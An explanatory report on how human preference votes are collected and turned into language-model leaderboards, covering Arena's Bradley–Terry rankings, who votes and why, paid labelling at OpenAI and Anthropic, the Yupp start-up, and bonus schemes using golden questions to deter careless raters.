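# Collecting human preference data to evaluate language models: incentives, sampling and coverage

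## What is human preference data, and which decisions shape it?

Human preference data records which answers people like better. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same prompt, most often from two different language models, and chooses one or, in some versions, calls a tie. This is called a pairwise comparison. A statistical model can turn many of these comparisons into a ranking of language models. The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Arena, a free public website that researchers opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and that later became LMArena. The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes.

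### Why people compare answers instead of marking them

Many tests of language models work from an answer key. MMLU, for example, is a large set of multiple-choice questions, and a program can mark it cheaply and get the same result every time. No key exists for a letter of condolence or a plan for a week in Lisbon. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, the post that introduced the website, gave this as their reason for turning to human judges: it is very hard to write a program that grades open-ended answers. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, the academic paper on the same site, added that fixed test questions can become contaminated over time, which makes the results less reliable. (The usual worry is that the questions end up in the text on which developers train new models.)

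Chiang and colleagues asked voters to compare two answers rather than score each one out of ten, because people score differently and a public website cannot train its visitors to use the same standard. A voter only needs to decide which answer is better. However, a vote for the better of two poor answers looks the same as a vote for the better of two excellent ones, and a weak preference counts as much as a strong one. The site's "both are bad" button recovers a little of this lost information.

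### One vote, from prompt to leaderboard

Suppose a visitor to Arena asks for a polite letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The site sends the request to two models and shows their letters side by side without the models' names, in a comparison called a battle. If the first answers are not enough to decide, the visitor can continue the conversation before voting. The site reveals which models wrote the letters only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast by people who already know the names do not count towards the ranking. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that contained the name of a model or its maker, because a model is no longer anonymous if its answer identifies it.

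Each comparison leaves a record of the prompt, the two answers, the identities of the two models and the choice. A single record provides very little information about either model. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before it appears on the leaderboard.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Counting wins would be a poor way to rank the models, since a model that mostly meets weak opponents wins more often. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, allows for the strength of the opposition by estimating every score at once. Each language model receives one number, written ξ, and the chance that model *a* beats model *b* depends only on the difference between their numbers:

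$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_a - \xi_b)}}$$

Two models with equal scores each have a one-half chance of winning. As *a*'s score rises relative to the other model's, its chance of winning approaches 1 without reaching it. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the predictions, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

Maximum likelihood estimation finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. If there are only two models and A wins 64 of 100 battles against B, the odds are 64 to 36, and the difference in scores is the natural logarithm of 64/36, or about 0.58. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

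If B wins 64 of 100 battles against a third model, C, the odds multiply and the formula predicts that A would beat C about 76% of the time, even if no voter has compared A and C. Newer leaderboards rely on the same property. For example, *DSArena* (2026), which ranks models on data analysis, uses a Bradley–Terry fit to put results against different opponents on one scale.

The prediction for A and C can be wrong. Voters might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and giving each model a single score cannot reproduce that cycle. Chiang and colleagues treat the scores as the best approximation the formula allows. They calculate the margins of error with a method that remains valid in large samples even when the true win rates do not follow the formula.

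### Reading the 400-point scale

Leaderboards rarely print ξ itself. They stretch it and add a constant, which gives numbers in the familiar range of chess ratings. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a ranking of models by the physical objects they design, sets out the conversion: multiply ξ by 400/ln 10, which is about 174, and add 1,000. In terms of the converted score *R*, the same model reads:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}$$

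A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one. Smaller leads mean much less than their size may suggest.

| Lead in points | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

On Arena's leaderboard of 22 November 2026, the first model had 1,527 points and the second had 1,520. With a seven-point lead, the first model should win about 51 of 100 battles against the second. The tenth model, at 1,501, should win about 46 of 100 against the first. Granite 4.1 8B, far down the list at 1,305, should beat the first model more than one time in five.

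LMArena introduced a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, which gives the best and worst positions the model could hold given the margins of error on all the scores. It treats two models with overlapping spreads as tied. More votes shrink the margins of error but do not make a seven-point lead any larger, so a leaderboard can show with high confidence that one model is better by an amount few users would notice.

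The scale comes from Chatbot Arena's first rating method, the Elo system from chess. Elo adjusts two players' ratings after every game, so recent games count more. This suits chess players, who can improve, but a language model with fixed weights stays the same, so the order of the votes should not matter. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, switched to Bradley–Terry for this reason and got more stable ratings, though it noted that companies can alter a hosted model without notice (*Chatbot Arena*, 2023).

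### What a score averages over

A predicted win rate of 64% is an average over voters and does not describe any particular one. If half the voters are programmers who prefer model A to model B 90% of the time, and everyone else prefers A only 38% of the time, the average is 64% and A leads by 100 rating points. Without the programmers, B would lead by about 85. Both figures are correct, but they come from averaging over different groups of voters.

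The same holds for prompts. Arena also publishes a ranking from prompts about software and IT services alone, for which Arena (2026) had 3,086,586 votes on the same November day. There the leader's margin over the runner-up was one point, against seven overall. (The leader's score was higher, at 1,549, but the levels of two separate rankings are not comparable. Only the gaps within each one carry meaning.)

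A model's score also depends on its opponents, because the Bradley–Terry formula is only an approximation. If the formula held exactly, the choice of opponents would not affect the model's expected score. Since it doesn't, the scores that fit the votes best depend on which pairs supply most of them. Chiang and colleagues therefore define a score relative to a particular distribution of pairs and votes, and by default they aim for one in which every pair is equally common.

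All three problems came up together in 2023, when LMSYS separated the votes for two versions of GPT-4. The March version had 1,201 points and the June version 1,152, a gap that predicts a 57% win rate for the older one. Voters may have preferred the March version, but the site's users and their prompts might also have changed between the two periods, and the March version had never faced the models that joined after July. The existing votes couldn't separate these explanations, so LMSYS put the March version back online and gathered 1,000 new votes. Its win rates stayed about as high, which is evidence that the difference was real.

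The size of these effects in practice is less certain. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate rankings by language to about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models. The top five models in the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average when only votes from one language family were counted. Some of that movement is probably noise, because parts of the analysis allowed groups with as few as 50 votes, which is too few to rank 52 models reliably. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an overall rank holds for speakers of every language.

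### Four decisions

Anyone who collects preference data decides, deliberately or by default, whom to recruit, what to offer them, which prompts to use and which models to pair.

Recruitment should start from the target population, the people whose preferences the data should describe. A hospital choosing an assistant for its nurses and a government studying its citizens need votes from different people, and collecting more votes from the wrong people won't help either of them. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, a population that suits only some questions.

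The incentive offered to participants affects who takes part and how they behave. Chatbot Arena offered free use of more than 50 models, which attracts people who already want to use them. Payment attracts other people and gives them a reason to finish quickly. A third option is to ask for votes inside software that people are using for their own work.

The collector can let participants write their own prompts or give everyone the same list. Participants' own prompts reflect what those participants want, so the mixture changes whenever the participants do. A fixed list keeps the tasks constant but depends on someone's guess about which tasks matter. The choice of prompts can greatly affect how far apart two models appear. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming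 games in Python and 53% of the time on film recommendations. Another AI model judged the responses, and 30 prompts per topic give only rough figures, but the gap between these two topics is wide.

How models are paired determines which comparisons get votes. Zheng and colleagues at first matched models they expected to be close in strength, then switched to choosing pairs uniformly at random. Analysts can later give more weight to votes on rare pairs, but they have no votes to weight for pairs that nobody saw.

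These decisions affect one another. If participants write the prompts, a reward that appeals to programmers will also increase the share of programming questions. It is therefore useful to treat the participants, reward, prompts and interface together as a "collection setting", and to be careful about attributing a difference between two settings to any one part.

### The meanings of "coverage"

Writers use "coverage" to mean several things. Coverage of people is whether the voters include the groups that make up the target population. Coverage of prompts is the range of tasks, topics and languages. Coverage of model pairs is which models have been compared, and how often. A dataset can have good coverage in one of these senses and poor coverage in another. Arena's 427 models form 90,951 possible pairs, so even nine million votes, spread evenly, would come to only about 100 per pair. Models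 that Arena retired early were also never compared with those it added later.

Statisticians use "coverage" in yet another sense, to mean how often a confidence interval contains the true value. A method for 95% intervals has correct coverage if about 95 in 100 of the intervals it produces do so. Chiang and colleagues tested their intervals by inventing sets of true scores and simulating votes from them, and found that the intervals contained those scores about as often as they should. This test doesn't measure coverage of people. The "true value" is the average over the kind of people who voted, so an interval method can have correct coverage even when the data leaves out entire countries.

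### Data for evaluation and data for training

Developers collected pairwise comparisons to train language models before Chatbot Arena existed, and they still do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers from an early version of a model, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. Often the developer first uses the comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will choose. As *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) sets out, the standard reward model has the same Bradley–Terry form as a leaderboard, but it gives a score *r* to a single answer *y* to a prompt *x*, whereas a leaderboard gives one score to a whole language model.

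$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

The two purposes call for different designs. A developer with a definite idea of good behaviour wants labellers who apply it consistently, and may regard disagreement among them as error, whereas in an evaluation disagreement can be part of the finding. Chiang and colleagues show how much the resulting datasets can differ by comparing figures for their own data, as of January 2024, with those for two others. These are Anthropic's HH, a dataset for training a helpful and harmless assistant, and OpenAssistant, a public project to gather training data for open models.

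| Dataset | People | Conversations | Conversations per person | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 143 | 338,704 | about 2,370 | 1 |
| OpenAssistant | 13,500 | 66,497 | about 5 | 35 |
| Chatbot Arena | 90,051 | 243,329 | about 3 | 149 |

A model trained on the first of these learns the preferences of 143 people. Outsiders seldom know even that much about recent models. Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents on six model families from five companies in *Decoding Alignment*. Most described the form of the comparisons but gave few details of how the companies chose and instructed labellers, selected prompts, or filtered the data.

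The same votes are often used both to rank models and to train them. Each battle records a prompt, two answers and a choice, which is the data needed to train a reward model, so a company that has paid to run its model on a public site has good reason to want it. Arena's policy provides for sharing conversations from tests of unreleased models with their developers, to help them improve those models, and Arena tells voters in *How It Works* that some of their feedback goes to developers. LMArena has told its users that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained". This is good for voters who want better models, but it complicates the ranking. A developer who trains on Arena's votes is fitting the model to Arena's voters and their prompts, so a higher score afterwards may come from that fit as well as from any improvement that other people would notice.

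## Who votes on a free public website, and why?

Arena neither pays nor selects its voters. People come because the site gives them something they want, usually an answer from a leading model, and their votes are a by-product. What the votes represent therefore depends on what visitors get at each step and what they have to do to get it.

### Inside a battle

In the original design of Chatbot Arena, a visitor first accepted terms of use that let LMSYS publish the data. The site then showed an empty text box with no set prompts, because LMSYS wanted variety. A visitor could paste in a broken computer program or ask for a poem about a cat. Two models answered, identified only as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor could reply to both or vote with one of four buttons, for a win by either model, a tie or two bad answers. Voting revealed the models' names. LMSYS added the "both are bad" button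 on 29 April 2023, five days after the site opened, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a study of the site's public voting records.

Since a redesign in May 2025, visitors can continue the conversation after voting. The site draws two new models and gives both of them the winning answer as context. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes data from April to July 2025, in which about 70% of votes were the first in their session and the longest session had 118 votes. By November 2026, Arena's home page also suggested tasks, such as building a dashboard or a browser game. Visitors can still ask for anything, but these suggestions probably bring in more programming requests than an empty box would.

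Visitors can use the models on Arena without taking part in a battle. Arena's FAQ describes a Side by Side mode, in which visitors pick two named models, and a Direct mode, in which they chat with one model and don't vote. Arena collects the votes from Side by Side for research but leaves them out of its rankings.

### Free answers in place of pay

LMSYS believed that letting people ask whatever they liked would give them a reason to take part, particularly since the service was free. A visitor with a real question gets two answers to it, and would have wanted to read at least one anyway. Comparing answers to set questions would be unpaid work. LMSYS did not test this argument, for example by giving some visitors a fixed list of questions, but the site received 4,700 valid votes in its first week, according to the launch post on Arena's blog.

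The offer has lost some of its value since then. In 2023, people who wanted GPT-4 in ChatGPT had to pay OpenAI $20 a month. By 2025 the vast majority of consumers were using free versions from the developers themselves, according to *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a draft economics paper based on Arena votes. These people gain little from Arena unless they want to compare several models or use one that costs money elsewhere. This probably tilts the audience towards people with a particular interest in AI.

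### Who came

By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models. English made up 77% of the conversations and Chinese 5%, and no other language reached 2%. The average conversation had 1.3 turns, so most voters asked one question and judged the answers. LMSYS was receiving 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day, with spikes when it introduced new models or updated the leaderboard. It estimated from web analytics that more than a million people had visited by March 2024, so roughly one visitor in ten had voted. Some of the others came only to chat.

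LMSYS expected its users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. This was a guess by people who knew the site well, and the paper gives no survey to support it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a critique of private evaluation, objects that outsiders do not know the voters' demographics or education. Arena describes a wider mix that includes students, developers and "everyday users", but it also gives no figures.

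Usage gives some indirect evidence of who votes. Caoui analysed 241,768 battles from the summer of 2024 and the spring and summer of 2025. Maths and coding made up 21% of the English ones. On ChatGPT, the share of such conversations fell from 12% to about 5% between 2024 and 2025. The higher share in the battles fits Caoui's description of the voters as researchers, engineers and early adopters, but it could also arise if ordinary people saved their hardest questions for a site that tests models. The share of battles in English fell from the 77% that LMSYS had reported to 54% in Caoui's 2024 data and 53% in the 2025 data. The population of a free website can therefore change noticeably without anyone deciding to recruit different people.

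### Regulars and newcomers

A leaderboard gives every vote the same weight, so people who vote often have much more influence than people who vote once. The records that Chen and colleagues studied contain about 1.8 million blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024, under 491,867 voter identifiers, or an average of 3.7 votes each. In the main analysis, which covers models whose versions never changed, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes. Identifiers seen over a period of at least a month made up 6% of the total and cast 29% of those votes. The identifiers come from internet addresses, so people who share an office may look like one voter, and a person who votes at home and at work may look like two.

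This matters because regulars and newcomers judge differently in at least one respect. Within the same month, votes from people who had already voted ten or more times were 2.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad".

Voters in general also became harder to satisfy. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.7 points a month; the overall share was 17%. Chen and colleagues found the increase when they compared each identifier only with its own earlier votes, so a change of audience cannot fully explain it. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, perhaps because they had already used better models elsewhere. Neither controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts nor removing the most active 1% of voters reduced the trend much.

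The effect on the ranking was much smaller. In 2024, among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat. A change in voters' standards can thus alter how often they reject both answers without much changing which one they prefer. But "both are bad" votes from 2023 and 2024 reflect different standards.

### What the exchange rewards

Visitors see both answers before they vote, so anyone whose problem is solved can copy the answer and leave. Those who do vote learn the models' names and have a very small influence on the leaderboard, and they get the same amount of both whether or not they vote carefully.

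Careful voting can take time. To check the public's votes, LMSYS asked graduate students to judge 160 battles and verify the facts with tools such as search engines, and each comparison took three to five minutes on average. Few people would spend that long on a film recommendation, and they may not need to. But a person who asks a medical question often cannot tell which answer is right without looking it up, and the site offers no extra reward for doing so.

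*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that Arena's data is filtered twice, because people decide whether to use the site and then whether to vote. Most battles appear to end without a vote. In April 2025, LMArena (2025) reported more than three million votes and tens of millions of battles. Even if "tens of millions" meant only 20 million, no more than about 15% of battles produced a vote. Many of the people who didn't vote may have found the two answers equally good, or too long to read. If so, the recorded votes contain too few ties and too few judgments of long answers. We cannot tell from the published totals whether this happened.

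Some voters are in a hurry. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a small arena that ran for four days, online and at a language-modelling conference in San Francisco. Its organisers counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and they discarded every vote from browsers that mostly failed this check. After these checks and some further filtering, 1,291 of 1,685 votes (77%) remained. In a second arena, 91% passed. Haste was probably only one reason votes were removed, since the organisers also excluded their own. Still, even with many specialists in the audience, the organisers could not assume that voters had read both answers.

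The lack of payment also has an advantage, because nobody earns money by clicking through a hundred battles and visitors with no interest in judging can leave. Visitors may still be tempted to press any button just to see the models' names.

### Curiosity, early access and influence

Besides getting a free answer, one reason people vote may be curiosity. The models' names are hidden until the end of each battle, so voters can try to guess them, and someone who follows AI closely may enjoy finding out that a little-known model has beaten a famous one.

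Another reason to visit is early access. Developers put unreleased models on the site under codenames, and Arena presents this to visitors as a chance to try models "often before they appear anywhere else". OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared there as "summit" before its release. By April 2025 the site had hosted more than 300 pre-release evaluations, which also raise questions of fairness between developers. LMArena said users had made it "loud and clear" that they valued frequent access to the best models and being among the first to use new ones, but it did not report how many people had said so or how it had collected their views. The company responded by showing the best models and the newest ones more often, so voters' wishes also affect which comparisons the data contains.

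A third motive is influence. Arena tells users that their votes directly shape the rankings, and *$100M in eight months*, a letter to users from its chief executive, Angelopoulos, compares voting on the site to democracy. The text ranking has more than nine million votes, so one more has almost no effect. The appeal may still work, because people vote in national elections, where a single vote also has almost no effect.

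The timing of votes is the best available evidence on these motives, but it is ambiguous. The early spikes after new models arrived are consistent with curiosity and a wish for early access. The spikes after leaderboard updates could reflect interest in the ranking or just the publicity an update brings. None of these explanations rests on a survey of voters. A surge in traffic can also coincide with a change in the mix of votes. On 7 August 2024, daily battles rose from about 5,800 to 7,500 and the share of "both are bad" votes jumped. As a precaution, Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis without that week.

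### From research project to company

Students and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena with donated computing power and sponsorship. It became a company called LMArena in April 2025 and raised $100 million from investors the next month. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million and shortened its name to Arena. It raised a further $200 million in October 2026, at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

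The money comes from developers and businesses that want to know how models perform. In September 2025 the company launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives them detailed analysis drawn from the site's users. By June 2026 its annualised revenue (recent income scaled to a full year) had reached $100 million. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that the chief executive acknowledged this income depends on how much customers use the service and does not recur automatically as a subscription would.

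The site also offers a service called Max, which has learned from millions of votes to pick a suitable model for each prompt, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. Visitors who only want a good answer can let Max choose, so they have less reason to compare two models themselves.

The site is still free for individuals, as it was in 2023, but a company now runs it instead of a university project. Someone who gave up a minute to help the university project might feel differently about helping a company sell analysis, though there is no good evidence either way. The company's incentives are mixed. It has a reason to look after the quality of votes, because its customers need to find them informative, but it also needs a large audience and the goodwill of developers who pay to have their models tested.

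### Ten million votes or 82 million?

The audience's current size is hard to determine. Two totals from mid-2026 differ by a factor of eight, and readers need to know what each one counts to interpret it.

| Date | Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | about 240,000 | votes on the original site | LMSYS |
| August 2024 | 1.8 million | blind votes in the public records | Chen and colleagues |
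| October 2025 | over 4.2 million | pairwise votes | Caoui |
| June 2026 | over 10 million | blind side-by-side comparisons | Constantin |
| Mid-2026 | over 82 million | "total votes", with no definition | Angelopoulos |
| November 2026 | 9.2 million | votes in the text ranking | Arena's leaderboard |

The figure of 82 million cannot be the number of votes in the text ranking, which had only 9.2 million several months later. The 10 million could include those votes along with blind votes on images and other media. It is unclear what the remaining 70 million or so are. They may include the Side by Side votes that Arena collects but does not count, votes that it filtered out, or far more votes on pictures and video than the total of 10 million allows for. The number printed on the leaderboard is the right one to use for judging how much evidence supports the ranking of text models.

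Angelopoulos also reports more than 700 million conversations and more than 10 million visitors a month. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. The conversations presumably include chats in Direct mode, where there is nothing to vote on, so this ratio doesn't measure how often people vote when asked.

### Volunteers for a cause and a public service

Free access to leading models is only one way to attract people without paying them. OpenAssistant, a public project with 13,500 contributors that gathered training data for open models, asked for much more work than voting. Its volunteers wrote prompts, wrote answers as if they were the assistant, and ranked one another's answers, without getting a leading model's reply to their own question in return. Many of them presumably took part because they wanted an open alternative to commercial chatbots. Some people will evidently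 do laborious tasks unpaid for a cause they believe in, but their idea of a good answer may differ from that of people who have never heard of open models.

The French government's site, compar:IA, is much closer to Arena. The Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate opened it in October 2024 to collect prompts and preferences in French, which are scarce in public datasets. It uses the same blind battles as Arena, on prompts the visitor chooses (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). After voting, visitors also see an estimate of the energy each answer used. They don't need an account and only have to tick one box, to consent to reuse of the data. As of January 2026, the site did not pay users, rank them or give them badges. It suggests prompts, but people use them for fewer than 6% of queries.

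By 7 February 2026, compar:IA had more than 300,000 visitors, 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. About 89% of the prompts were in French. There were roughly four votes for every ten prompts, which looks like a much higher rate than Arena's. The comparison is loose because a conversation can contain several prompts, and the paper does not make entirely clear whether the 250,000 includes reactions to single messages.

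Termignon and colleagues argue that the data reflects spontaneous public engagement because there are no explicit incentives, but their own account of where users come from makes this doubtful. Schools and universities use compar:IA widely, and more than 1,400 people have registered as potential leaders of workshops built around it. Pix, a national platform that teaches and certifies digital skills, has made it part of its AI course. The team expected this to bring in more than 1.5 million students during 2026, five times the number of people who had visited the site in its first sixteen months. Pupils who compare two answers because a teacher set the exercise are not taking part spontaneously, even though they are unpaid. Their votes widen the range of people in the data, since they may never have chosen to visit an AI website, but they may also be less interested in the answers than people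 who ask their own questions.

The team acknowledges other weaknesses. It believes its users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that its outreach reinforces this. Because the state publishes the conversations, people are reluctant to enter confidential work. The site's emphasis on French may lead people to ask more about French language and culture than they do in daily life. Some voters may not read both answers.

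It is difficult to find out how much any of this affects the results, because the site asks for no account or personal details. This makes it easier to take part, but it also means that Termignon and colleagues cannot describe their voters by age, education or profession. They therefore cannot check whether pupils and pensioners prefer different models, or give more weight to a group that rarely votes.

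## What changes when participants are paid?

Paying participants lets the collector choose them by age or profession, test them first, set the prompts and invite the same people back, which is hard to do with anonymous visitors to a free website. But someone who votes for money may not care about either answer. Collectors have paid in three main ways: contracts with selected labellers, fees to crowdworkers for short tasks, and credits or cash for a website's ordinary users.

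### Selected labellers at OpenAI and Anthropic

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked several answers to the same prompt and wrote replies to delicate requests. They also said which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with its own researchers on the flagging and ranking, and an average score of six out of seven on the written replies, but did not apply these cutoffs rigidly.

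OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, much more data than a single vote. OpenAI told the labellers to put helpfulness first when ranking answers for training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeller could therefore follow the instructions correctly both times and rank the same answers differently.

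The screened labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group without the screening test, to see whether its results held for people who had not produced the training data. This second group agreed about 77% of the time. The test may have selected people who judged as the researchers did, but there is no sign that it selected a more consistent group.

Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant when it collected the dataset described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022). The 143 workers talked with a model and chose the better of two replies at each turn. In some conversations they tried to provoke bad behaviour, and there they chose the more harmful reply. Anthropic screened workers by reading samples of their writing and did not filter them by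 agreement. Their choices later matched those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may have been carelessness and some a real difference of opinion, but we can't tell how much of each from this figure alone.

Chalkidis worries that developers' more recent silence about this work hides the labour behind the models. Quality checks also seem informal. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) write in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that companies rely on an honour code or slow checking by experts.

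### Half an hour on Prolific

Most academic studies hire crowdworkers for a single session. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a person, recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid online research. The task took about 30 minutes and paid $14 an hour, or about $7. Participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile of themselves and a list of 100 recent queries. They then compared pairs of answers in the context of their own memories. Few unpaid visitors to a website would do all of this.

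The study collected 972 paid preference judgments, plus 75 repeats to test whether people would make the same choice twice. Quality filtering removed about 16% of the 972, leaving 821 judgments from 87 people.

### Yupp: rewards for ordinary users

Yupp, a start-up that opened to the public in June 2025, tried to combine Arena's free access with payment. SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025) describes a service with more than 500 models. Users typed any prompt, saw two or more answers, chose one and gave reasons. For this they earned credits, which they could spend on more use of the models or exchange for cash or cryptocurrency.

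The service paid users through digital scratch cards. A reporter who tried it for Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt* usually found between 0 and 250 credits on each card, worth up to 25 cents at 1,000 credits to the dollar. Prompts also cost credits, so users made money only if their cards paid more than they spent. The minimum withdrawal was 5,000 credits according to Tom's Guide and 6,000 according to Bankless' *yupp a refreshing take on train to earn*, which may have described a different date. The reporter made $6 in about half an hour but estimated that users would typically earn $1 to $5 an hour.

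Several of these rules discouraged people from voting only for money. Yupp capped withdrawals at $10 a day and $50 a month, so nobody could make a living from one account. The charge for prompts made repeated clicking less profitable, and Yupp promised more credits for better feedback. But neither SiliconANGLE nor a16z crypto's *Investing in Yupp*, a post by the start-up's main investor, explained how Yupp measured the quality of feedback. The Tom's Guide reporter earned more by ticking more feedback options, which takes little extra thought. Coding questions and logic puzzles also seemed to pay better. If users noticed this, the rewards would have changed which prompts they wrote as well as how they judged the answers.

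Yupp also stored each choice as a digitally signed record. a16z crypto overstated the protection this design gives when it claimed that "no one can manipulate the rewards or results". A signature can show that nobody has altered a vote since the user cast it, but not whether the user read the answers.

Yupp announced its closure on 31 March 2026, according to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026), a Chinese report on Arena's revenue. TelecomLive's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why* reported that users had until 15 April to download their data. Yupp had signed up more than 1.3 million users and had some AI laboratories as paying customers. Its chief executive, Pankaj Gupta, said the product had not found a strong enough market. In the statement, quoted by Infinity Compliance, he blamed the rise of AI agents that use tools and outside services: "The future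 is not just models but agentic systems." The company planned to return its remaining money to investors.

Agents are unlikely to fully explain Yupp's closure, because Arena was selling evaluations to the same kind of customer and its revenue was growing quickly. Yupp also had to fund a reward for each vote, which Arena does not, but Gupta did not blame the rewards in the quoted remarks. The closure shows that 1.3 million sign-ups were not enough to sustain the business, but it is weak evidence about the quality of paid votes.

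### Why fast clicking pays

Suppose a company pays $30 for a session of 100 comparisons. A careful worker who spends 75 seconds on each comparison finishes in 125 minutes and earns $14.40 an hour. One who spends 15 seconds on each and picks at random finishes in 25 minutes and earns $72 an hour. If the company cannot tell their votes apart, a worker who cares only about money will pick at random.

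An hourly wage removes the reward for finishing early, but it does not make participants attentive. Many "hourly" rates in online research are fixed fees divided by the expected time, so they still reward speed.

Someone who pays for effort they cannot see faces what economists call a principal–agent problem. Liu and colleagues represent effort by a number θ between 0 and 1. In one version of their model, a worker judges a comparison properly with probability θ and otherwise flips a coin. If careful voters would prefer model A 64% of the time, and workers flip a coin on half the comparisons, A wins only 57% of the time, and its lead shrinks from 100 rating points to about 49.

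Random votes shrink the gaps between models' scores on a leaderboard but do not, on average, change their order. Lazy shortcuts can do more damage. A worker who always picks the longer answer consistently biases the results towards models that write at length, and collecting more votes from that worker won't remove the bias.

### A bonus for known answers

The usual remedy is to mix in some "golden questions", comparisons for which the company already knows the right choice, and to pay a bonus for getting them right. Let *g* be the share of golden questions, *b* the bonus for each correct one, *p* a careful worker's chance of being correct, and *c* what the extra effort on one comparison costs the worker. Guessing is right half the time. If workers cannot tell which questions are golden, effort pays when

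$$g \times b \times \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) > c$$

In the example, working carefully takes an extra minute. If the worker could earn $12 an hour elsewhere, that minute is worth 20 cents. With *p* at 90%, *g* times *b* must exceed 50 cents.

| Share of golden questions | Bonus per correct answer must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5% | $10 |
| 10% | $5 |
| 25% | $2 |

These figures assume that each worker can do only one session. If another session is always available, workers can use the time they save by clicking through to earn more in the next one, so the bonus has to be larger.

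At the 10% rate, a careful worker would collect about $45 in bonuses over the session and a guesser about $25. The company could recover part of this money by lowering the basic fee. A single bonus for passing a test is cheaper. Suppose the company offers $30 to anyone who gets at least eight of the ten golden questions right. A careful worker passes 93% of the time and a guesser about 5%. Their expected bonuses are $27.89 and $1.64, and the difference of about $26 more than covers the $20 cost of effort.

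Workers can also judge most comparisons carefully and click through the rest. Someone who clicks through a tenth of them passes 85% of the time, which costs about $2.50 in expected bonus and saves only $2 of effort, so workers do better by judging every comparison carefully.

Making everything ten times larger, with 1,000 comparisons, 100 golden questions, a pass mark of 80 and a bonus of $300, does not stop workers from taking shortcuts. A careful worker now passes about 99.9% of the time, and one who clicks through a tenth of the comparisons still passes about 96% of the time. The shortcut costs roughly $11 in expected bonus but saves $20 of effort, so the worker gains by taking it. The longer test measures effort more accurately, but this also lets workers see how much they can safely skip. To discourage skipping, the company has to raise the pass mark.

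Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If effort were fixed, the uncertainty about who passes would fall exponentially as the number of golden questions, *n*, grew. When workers adjust their effort to the test, the variance of the result falls only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), even under the best contract that still gets the desired effort. Going from 25 golden questions to 100 would cut the variance by a factor of about 2.4. The remaining uncertainty costs the company money, because workers who dislike risk want extra pay for a bonus they might miss through bad luck.

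### Which questions work as checks?

A good golden question, used to check whether workers are paying attention, has a clear answer and looks like the other questions. Liu and colleagues derive both requirements from their model. If careful people split evenly on a question, their votes look the same as random ones. Workers who can recognise the checks can pay attention to those alone.

The team found suitable questions by using a reward model to predict people's choices and selecting the comparisons where the prediction was furthest from 50–50. On most of the six existing preference datasets, the model's predictions matched the human choice more than 90% of the time among the 10% of comparisons where it was most confident. Liu and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred such questions and having experts remove bad ones. If there are too few, workers may learn to recognise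 them.

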